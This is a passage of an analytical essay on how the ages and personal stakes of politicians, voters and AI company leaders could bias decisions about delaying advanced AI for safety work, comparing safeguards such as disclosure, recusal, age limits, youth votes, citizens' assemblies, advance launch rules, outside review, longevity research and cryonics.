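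Giving people influence in proportion to their stake in the pace of AI leads to contradictory results, depending on how that stake is measured. If developers skip a year of safety work that would have cut the catastrophe risk from 10% to 9%, an 80-year-old's chance of reaching a treatment ten years away changes about six times as much as a 25-year-old's. But the 25-year-old would lose about six times as many ordinary years of life in a catastrophe now. The two would disagree about which measure to use, which is a good reason to give them one vote each.

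A worldwide vote is unlikely, but the principle could still require decision-makers to review how their choices affect people who have no vote. Fung and Gray also suggest treating it as a "tripwire", a warning to look more closely when a decision harms people who have no influence over it. The pace of AI triggers that warning for almost everyone outside the United States and China, and for about two billion children worldwide.

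### Acting for the young and resembling them

Political theorists distinguish between representatives who act for a group and those who resemble it. A 75-year-old senator who worries about her grandchildren may act for the young when a 35-year-old colleague with a fortune in AI shares does not.

*Age Inequalities in Political Representation* (Stockemer and Sundström, 2023) finds that political decision-makers around the world tend to be much older than the average voter. American representatives are about 20 years older than the average American, according to the Ash Center's *Youth Without Representation*.

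The table shows how this could affect decisions about AI. It assumes that everyone faces American death rates, that the treatment is ten years away and that the catastrophe risk is 10%. "Fall needed" is again how far that risk would have to fall, in percentage points, to make waiting an extra year worthwhile, here for a self-interested person of the median age. Voters' ages come from *Why we need to break the grip of 'oldigarchy'* (Moyn, 2026), an extract from the legal historian Samuel Moyn's book *Gerontocracy in America*.

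| Group | Median age (approximate) | Annual death risk now | Annual death risk in 10 years' time | Fall needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world's people | 31 | 0.15% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| US adults | 48 | 0.35% | 0.7% | 0.7 |
| Voters in US presidential elections | 52 | 0.45% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| Voters in US primaries | 65 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 2.6 |
| US senators | 65 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 2.6 |

The median senator's annual death risk is nearly four times that of the median American adult and about nine times that of someone of the world's median age. If an extra year of safety work would cut the catastrophe risk from 10% to 9%, the median adult should want it, but the median senator should not, because the senator would need a cut of 2.6 points. Politicians' better health narrows the gap. If senators die at 56% of the average rate, as American politicians recently have, the median senator would need a cut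 of about 1.4 points, which is still twice the median adult's figure.

The median senator is about the same age as the median primary voter. Moyn thinks the age of politicians matters less than the age of voters and of the rich, who pay for campaigns. The most common age of political donors has been as high as 70 in recent elections. A 40-year-old who replaced an 80-year-old senator would have a different personal stake in AI but would answer to much the same voters and donors.

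### Does the imbalance make decisions less legitimate?

The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure, author of *Justice Across Ages* (2021), calls the absence of young adults from parliament "a likely barrier to the enactment of intergenerationally just policies" in a passage quoted in the course notes *MODULE 5* (2025). She nevertheless accepts much of the case for not worrying about that absence. Young people may get their turn later, whereas a woman whom parliament excludes stays excluded all her life. Experience is also relevant to the job in a way that sex and race are not.

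In *Better Procedures for Fairer Outcomes*, Bidadanure describes a 1990 Swiss vote on whether to phase out nuclear power. The proposal won 64% of voters aged 18 to 29 and 57% of those in their thirties, but only 47% overall, so older voters defeated it. The vote shows that age can divide people over a long-term risk. Bidadanure acknowledges that it is weaker evidence about parliaments, because young members would still have had to please an older electorate.

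She also argues that an impartial planner would have to forget their own age, and since nobody can really do that, an assembly should at least include people of every age. Including the young would also have symbolic value, because a parliament without them suggests that they are unfit to rule. In 1972 the Democratic Party introduced quotas for young delegates at its national convention. The Vietnam War, which fell most heavily on the young, had made their absence harder to defend.

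Treating age groups differently is usually defended on the grounds that everyone passes through each age. This defense works better for pensions than for AI. A 25-year-old who pays for other people's pensions can expect to draw one later, but someone who is 25 now will not reach the median senator's age until about 2066. If a launch in the 2030s goes wrong, they will not live to have a turn in power, and if it goes well, the most important decision will already have been made.

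Moyn complains more broadly that the old let long-term problems get worse, because delay appeals to people who have little time left. This would be a reason to fear that an ageing electorate will neglect catastrophe risk. But he also describes an ageing society as "more set on preservation than on renovation", which suggests that older voters would resist AI. If he is right, the old may impose their preferences on the young by delaying AI rather than by hurrying it.

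In *A Yale professor says America is now an 'oldigarchy'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the professor says that young people are alienated from democracy and are not voting. The Loop's *Let young people into politics* cites a 2020 Cambridge University report that found satisfaction with democracy was falling fastest among people aged 18 to 34. This is evidence that governments are losing legitimacy in Weber's sense. It is less clear that the age of politicians is the cause, since young people have other grievances, such as the cost of housing.

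However, voters chose these politicians and usually knew how old they were. Age is also a poor guide to opinion. In Britain's 2010 general election, voters aged 18 to 24 split almost evenly between the Conservatives (30%), Labour (31%) and the Liberal Democrats (30%). The New Republic, reviewing Moyn's book, notes that several of the most powerful people around Trump are in their forties, and argues that money matters more than age. It reports that about 900 billionaires supply nearly 20% of the money in federal politics.

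The review in Washington Monthly (2026) rejects Moyn's claim that people who will die soon do not care about the future, citing grandparents as a counterexample. It also asks whether his argument would require Black Americans to retire earlier than others, since they die younger on average. The same problem would arise if nearness to death counted against a leader's right to decide about AI. A poor man of 60 may be more likely to die in a given year than a rich man of 70, and it would be perverse to give him less say because he is poor.

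Age imbalance is therefore a real but fairly minor defect in an elected legislature's claim to decide, and the exclusion of foreigners is a much larger one. *Age Justice in a Globalized World* criticises Bidadanure for leaving global justice out of her account. A Senate that matched the ages of Americans exactly would still represent only about 4% of the people at risk, and the other 96% are younger on average than Americans.

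### When a leader only appears selfish

Legitimacy in Weber's sense consists of what people believe, so the appearance of bias can damage it even if the leader is unbiased. If many young people came to think that an 80-year-old president had rejected a pause to save himself, they would be less willing to accept his decision. The same could happen to a young president who imposed a long pause and seemed indifferent to the dying. A pause would be especially fragile because it would need companies, researchers and other governments to co-operate. So far there is little sign that the public suspects anyone of such a motive.

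An elected leader does not lose the moral right to decide merely by appearing to have a selfish motive. Otherwise, opponents could strip a government of its authority by inventing a motive for it. But if the leader has a real stake and bases the decision on test results that the public cannot see, people cannot tell whether the judgement is honest or biased. Someone who exposes them to a risk of death arguably owes them reasons they can check. The fault is withholding those reasons, and a 41-year-old with shares in an AI company could commit it as easily as an 80-year-old who hoped for a cure.

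The appearance of a conflict of interest is a greater risk for a chief executive than for a president, because a chief executive has no public mandate and can carry on only as long as the public and its government tolerate what he is doing.

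## Safeguards and what each would fix

One way to address suspicion about a leader's motives is to require the leader to publish them. Disclosure is meant to improve the judgement of both the leader and the people who rely on what the leader tells them. The leader keeps the same stake and stays in charge, whereas other safeguards change the stake or give the decision to someone else.

### Disclosure

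A leader's age is already public, and anyone can look up the death rates for that age. Other facts that bear on an age-driven stake are easier to hide. Members of Congress must list their investments, but the head of a private company generally need not disclose that he has invested in a longevity start-up, signed a contract to have his body frozen after death, or gone into AI because he fears death.

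Requiring a decision-maker to disclose his conflicts of interest could backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make advice more biased. The experiment, which Cain's doctoral dissertation describes in detail, involved 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students were advisers and examined each jar closely. The others, the estimators, saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value, earning more the closer they came. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. Two other groups earned more when it was too high, and in one of these, a note under the advice told the estimator about the adviser's incentive.

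The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Compared with their own private estimates, advisers with a hidden conflict exaggerated by $3.32 on average, and those with a disclosed one by $7.10. Estimators who were told of the conflict discounted the advice a little more, but not enough. Their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. They also earned less, though that difference was only borderline significant.

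*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) offers two explanations. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it, and advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest may feel freer to mislead. The second has more support, since people in a follow-up study judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. Similarly, an 80-year-old president who had told voters he hoped AI would cure ageing might feel that his openness left him free to argue as hard as he liked.

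Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, some advisers gained only if the other person chose the worse of two gambles. Of those who received the bad advice, 52% followed it when the adviser hid this incentive and 81% when the adviser disclosed it, although they trusted the advice less after disclosure. Refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. The effect was weaker when the information came privately from an outside source, which suggests that a public register would work better than a chief executive telling legislators about his longevity investments in person.

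The effect of disclosure depends largely on whether the person can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled and advised people who could see only a corner of it. When the advisers could not avoid a conflict, disclosure raised their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. When they could decline the conflict, 63% accepted it if it would stay hidden, but only 33% did if they would have to disclose it.

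People can't avoid being old, so a disclosure rule about age resembles the experiment in which disclosure backfired, but they can choose not to own shares in AI companies, so a rule about shares resembles the one in which it helped. Longevity investments are harder to classify, because a founder could sell his stake in a longevity company to avoid declaring it and still want to live just as much as before. If he also stopped funding research on ageing or cancelled a cryonics contract, he would have fewer other chances of a long life and slightly more reason to hurry AI.

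Some later experiments found that disclosure reduces bias, especially where listeners can punish bad advisers or learn from experience. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. That objection is particularly strong for AI because nobody knows the true risk of catastrophe. Nobody can show that a leader who puts it at 5% is lying, and the leader may well believe that estimate.

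The case against disclosure has limits too. Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* quotes Cain and colleagues, who call their experiment "admittedly stylized" and doubt that disclosure always hurts the people who receive advice. The students in the experiment guessed the value of coins without journalists or rival experts to help them. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they could compare it with advice from someone without a conflict, but only if they received both at once and knew which was which. A legislature that heard a company's risk estimate alongside an independent one would come close to meeting those conditions.

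### Standing aside

Recusal works only if the decision can pass to someone without a stake in it, and almost everyone has a stake in the general pace of AI. If Trump recused himself from a decision about a ten-year halt, it would pass to Vance, whose younger age gives him a reason to favour delay, though he has argued for speed.

Recusal works better when a decision-maker has a large stake in one longevity company and the decision concerns that company. OpenAI has worked with Retro Biosciences, a start-up funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on an AI model that redesigns proteins used to turn ordinary cells into stem cells. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that Altman was not directly involved. Someone else could easily run such a project, so OpenAI would lose little by keeping him out of it. The weakness is that the people who decide in a chief executive's place still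 work for him and know what he owns.

A holding in Retro might also give its owner a reason to favour faster AI in general, because better AI could make the company more valuable. Standing aside cannot solve that problem, since a chief executive who withdrew from every decision about pace would no longer be doing the job. A board could instead require him to sell the shares, or let only directors who own none decide on the few most dangerous launches, though neither measure would affect his wish to live longer.

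### Age limits

Many American voters want to bar older politicians from office. Change Research's *Voters Back Age Limits for Government Officials* (2026), a survey of 2,006 registered voters, found that 83% wanted a maximum age for members of Congress and 79% wanted one for presidents. Among supporters of a limit, 30% chose 65, 31% chose 70, 21% chose 75 and 12% chose 80 or more. Another poll, reported in Michigan Public's *In new poll, Americans voice broad bipartisan support for age caps* (2026), found that older people were as likely as younger ones to support a cap for Congress, though Congress isn't seriously considering one.

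America Magazine's *It is time to consider age limits for our political leaders* (2026) calls for a constitutional amendment to restrict the country's higher offices to people under 75. An ordinary law would probably not be enough. The Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that states cannot add to the Constitution's qualifications for Congress, so the age limit that North Dakota voters approved in 2024 is open to challenge.

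The usual arguments for an age limit don't involve life extension. Craig (2026), in *Age Limits for Federal Office Are Wildly Popular*, argues that incumbents are almost impossible to defeat and that some stay in office long after their health has failed. Five members of the current Congress had died by the time he wrote. He notes that the House first passed Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" by one vote, when deaths had left three Democratic seats empty.

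These may be good reasons for an age limit, but a limit set for these reasons would do little about the personal stake that comes with age. With a treatment ten years away, a 74-year-old president would still gain between four and five percentage points if it arrived a year sooner, compared with 6.0 for an 80-year-old. If the treatment were 20 years away, the people with the most to gain would be 69, and a limit of 70 or 75 would leave them in office. Such a limit would also have kept out Biden, who at 80 signed an order that favoured caution.

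American law further restricts the use of age limits in companies. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers from the age of 40, including every chief executive discussed here who works for an American company. The text published by GovInfo does allow a company to make a senior executive retire at 65 if he has held such a post for two years and is entitled to an immediate pension of at least $44,000 a year. A company could therefore set a retirement age for such executives, but it could not lawfully refuse a 58-year-old a job because he might want AI to save his life.

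The Act also makes an exception where age is "reasonably necessary to the normal operation" of a business, according to the text published by the EEOC, which enforces it. Courts have read this exception narrowly, in cases about jobs such as flying airliners. To use it here, a company would need to show that nearly all older executives were unsafe, or that it had no practical way to tell which ones were. The evidence that older executives tend to take fewer risks would weaken the company's case.

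### Mixed-age boards and youth quotas

A board can balance its members' stakes without excluding anyone. Suppose seven directors, aged 42, 50, 58, 65, 67, 70 and 80, vote purely out of self-interest on whether to take an extra year for safety work. The treatment is ten years away and the catastrophe risk is 10%. The majority will side with the 65-year-old in the middle, who would support the delay only if it cut the risk by at least 2.6 percentage points. If a 28-year-old and a 35-year-old replace the two oldest directors, the middle director is 50 and would need a cut of only about 0.8 points, close to the 0.7 points that would justify the year if everyone in the world counted equally.

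No study has tested whether mixed-age boards make better decisions about AI. In practice, directors defer to founders, who may hold most of the votes. At companies whose founders are in their early forties, requiring a mix of ages would also mean adding older directors. That might be useful for other reasons, but it would give the board's members, on average, a stronger personal interest in developing AI quickly.

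Youth quotas in parliaments tend to be small. Rwanda reserves two of the 80 seats in its lower house for young people, and Uganda reserves five seats in a parliament of more than 500. Members in these seats can raise issues that others neglect, but they will rarely decide a vote. A larger quota would have more effect, though parties could still fill it with young people who own shares in AI companies.

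### Extra votes for the young

Changing how much each person's vote counts would have a broader effect, because politicians of every age would have to respond to it. In a 1998 article, the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs examined several such schemes, including taking the vote away from the elderly, giving younger voters more weight, and giving parents extra votes on behalf of their children. He was willing to judge voting rules by whether they lead to just results. Someone who thinks equal respect requires equal votes will reject most of these schemes even if they work well.

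William MacAskill, another philosopher, proposed in 2019 that the vote of someone aged 18 to 27 might count six times as much as that of someone aged 68 or over, with intermediate weights for the ages in between. He estimated that this would lower the age of the median American voter from 55 to 40. Under the same assumptions as for the board, a self-interested median voter would then accept an extra year of safety work if it cut the risk by at least about 0.4 points, instead of 1.2. The impartial threshold is 0.7, so the scheme would overshoot but come somewhat closer than equal votes do.

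Age-weighted voting seems fair over a lifetime, since everyone would have a heavier vote when young and a lighter one when old. But people already 70 when it begins would get only the lighter vote, and they would be even worse off if delay also deprived them of a cure for ageing. Extra votes for parents would be easier to defend, because they would represent children who can't vote, and the conscription study suggests that politicians, at least, act to protect their own children. Neither scheme would give foreigners a say or change what happens inside companies.

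### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to resemble the population. They hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 such members and a judge as its chair. It recommended that the country relax its ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum. An assembly on AI would include old and young people in proportion to their numbers. Few of its members would own enough AI shares to sway their judgment, and none would have built a career at an AI company. The negotiation experiments suggest that being on neither side would help them judge the evidence fairly.

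Organisers could also draw members from every country. One precedent is the Global Assembly of 2021, which brought together about 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change. Governments could ignore its conclusions, and companies could ignore those of an assembly on AI unless a law gave it some power. Its members would also have to rely on experts to estimate the catastrophe risk, and many of those who know the newest systems best work for the companies that want to release them.

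### Fixing the rules in advance

Leaders could keep their authority but commit to launch conditions before they see the test results. If people become biased while taking in evidence, deciding beforehand what counts as safe enough leaves less room for wishful interpretation. A leader already knows his age when he writes the rule, so his age could influence what he writes. But a rule that a 42-year-old founder writes today would still bind him at 65, when he might be more tempted to hurry.

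Bostrom gives another reason to prefer a policy to a fixed date. In one of his models, a newly built system's risk of causing a catastrophe is unknown at first and could be anything from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work lowers the risk by a fifth, developers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk, so a system with an 80% risk fails four times in five. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it keeps failing, which a fixed delay doesn't allow.

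These tests can identify a terrible system but usually cannot tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. A threshold of 10% would therefore leave much to judgement, and a leader eager to proceed could choose the lower estimate. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

A rule should also cover how fast safety work is reducing the risk. On the impartial estimate, developers should keep waiting as long as another year would cut a 10% risk by at least 0.7 percentage points. A threshold based only on the level of risk could make them launch while safety work was still advancing quickly, or wait for decades after it had stalled, which would harm older people most.

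Voluntary rules are easy to rewrite. Anthropic has revised its safety policy several times since 2023, often for sensible reasons, because early rules can turn out to be badly designed. But the person who wants to launch a model may also be the one who decides that a rule is out of date. Requiring a regulator or an independent board to approve changes would make it harder to weaken a rule for the sake of a launch.

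### Outside review

Reviewers outside a company can check whether it has kept to its rules and whether its risk estimates are reasonable, without needing to know why anyone holds an opinion. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from its own models, with access to material that Anthropic left out of the public version. METR broadly agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning.

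This kind of access lets reviewers test claims that the public has to take on trust. But reviewers depend on the company for access, and it can limit what they see and publish.

METR can criticise a launch but has no power to stop one. A reviewer with that power would come under more pressure, and the experiment with professional auditors suggests that it would matter who paid the reviewer. Reviewers' own ages and hopes could also influence their judgment, so a panel should probably include both older and younger people.

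### Longer life without advanced AI

Funding ageing research that does not depend on advanced AI can reduce older decision-makers' personal stake in fast AI development. People who expect to be healthy in 30 years can wait for safer AI, and they would lose more in a catastrophe.

In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, even without advanced AI. It might then make sense to launch AI in 50 years, after safety work has reduced the risk to a minimum. Five years at today's death rates plus 45 years at a tenth of them equals 9.5 years at today's rates, so the whole wait would involve fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would now. People would become more patient as soon as they were confident the treatment was coming, even before it existed.

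Slowing ageing would help the young much more than the old. Suppose that, starting in five years, people aged only one year per decade. At American death rates, someone who is 42 today would have a more than 80% chance of surviving Bostrom's 50-year wait. Someone who is 80 would have less than a 1% chance, because their annual risk of death would be about 8% when the slowdown began at 85 and would keep rising slowly. Most people could then accept the wait, but Trump and Ellison would have almost as much reason to hurry as before unless medicine could reverse ageing.

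Bostrom doubts that such medicine will come soon, because trials and distribution take a long time, and considers a breakthrough more plausible if advanced AI is still several decades away. One reader complained that he never estimates how likely a breakthrough is, even though he admits that one could delay the best launch date considerably. Bostrom also finds that a breakthrough might matter less than expected. In one set of calculations, death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AI is ready to launch. The best pause becomes longer, but not dramatically, because most of the safety gains come early and the people in the model discount the future at 3% a year, though they would wait longer at 1.5%.

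For several years, people on internet forums have discussed using longevity research to make AI safer. One post argued that people who build AI may see it as a gamble on living for centuries, and that if nobody can persuade them to care about distant generations, human researchers could "placate" them by extending life in other ways. Another post expressed hope that reversing ageing would end the feeling of having nothing to lose.

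In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) suggests that hopelessness about ageing makes people more tolerant of AI risk, and says he has often heard people defend haste on the grounds that ageing will otherwise certainly kill them. He therefore wants donors to fund a study that would give middle-aged mice eight treatments in combination. The wider programme's goal is to at least double the mice's remaining lifespan, which he compares to treating people at 50 and having them live to 110 on average instead of 80. An earlier study of four treatments fell short of this goal, although their effects added up. Wood is executive director of the charity that would run the study, so he has his own interest in the argument.

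The most serious objection to longevity research as a safeguard is that it is too slow. Wood hopes for the mouse result by the end of 2030, and in one possible scenario affordable treatments take at least five years off people's biological age by 2035. Even then, someone who is 80 now would be 90 in 2036 with the death risk of an 85-year-old. If the risk of catastrophe were 10%, they would still accept an extra year of safety work only if it cut that risk by about 7.7 percentage points. The "placate" post concedes that longevity research probably wouldn't help if advanced AI arrived within ten years.

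Success might also depend on advanced AI. Many people who want to speed up AI development think metabolism is too complicated for human scientists to master without it. Wood replies that what researchers lack is data on how treatments work in combination, and that existing AI could analyse the results. If he is right, even a superintelligence might have to wait for slow experiments on living animals, and an older leader should expect less benefit from rushing to build one.

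The forum author raised other objections to his own idea. AI researchers may care more about money, status or discovery than about living longer, so someone should ask them before spending billions to placate them. Longer working lives might also give the people pushing AI forward more years to do so. These are reasons not to replace AI safety work with longevity research, and Wood does not propose doing that. By his figures, age-related diseases cause 70% of all deaths, so the research would be worth funding even if it made no leader more patient.

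### Cryonics

Cryonics is the practice of preserving a body or brain at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future technology can revive the person. Companies sell it for about $30,000 to $200,000. It might reduce an older person's hurry, because someone who died before the treatment arrived might still benefit from it. But nobody has revived a preserved person, and nobody knows whether today's methods save enough of the brain.

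How much cryonics increases a person's willingness to wait depends on how much he trusts it. Take an 80-year-old who expects the treatment in ten years and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. If he gives preservation a 5% chance of working, no reduction in that risk would make him accept another year's wait. If he gives it a 50% chance, he should accept the extra year if it lowers the risk by about four percentage points. He would have to be more than 80% confident in preservation for a one-point reduction to be enough. Few people are likely to be that confident, so cryonics is at best a weak hedge. It also fails if the company storing the body goes bankrupt, or if AI kills everyone who might have carried out the revival.

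### Cost, fairness and money

The table compares the safeguards, including whether they would also limit the influence of shares in AI companies.

| Safeguard | Acts on | Main cost | Fairness to older people | Effect on financial stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Judgement | Some loss of privacy; may increase bias | Fair if it covers investments and not health | Useful, since people can sell shares |
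| Recusal | Authority | Some loss of expertise | Fair if it depends on holdings and not age | Strong in decisions about one company |
| Age limits | Authority | Loss of experienced people | Poor | None |
| Mixed-age boards and quotas | Authority | Small | Fair if every age group has seats | Little |
| Extra votes for the young | Authority | A new voting system | Poor for those already old | Little |
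| Citizens' assemblies | Authority and judgement | Small, but slow | Good | Strong if the assembly has real power |
| Advance rules and outside review | Judgement | Delay; access to company secrets | Good, if the rules count deaths from waiting | Strong |
| Longevity research | Stake | Perhaps billions of dollars | Good | None |
| Cryonics | Stake | Tens of thousands of dollars or more per person | Good if voluntary | None |

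Age limits are a poor safeguard by nearly every measure. They exclude older people who favour caution along with those who favour speed, and could replace an 80-year-old who owns no AI shares with a 45-year-old who owns many. Advance rules and outside review are much better safeguards against conflicts of interest among the current leaders of AI companies, because most of them have more to gain from money than from an early cure for ageing. A reviewer's finding that a company has underestimated a danger is useful whether the cause was greed, fear of death or an honest mistake.

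If AI would have gone well, rules that slow it down will still lead to the deaths of some older people it would have saved. Of the safeguards in this section, only longevity research would give older people much in return for waiting.
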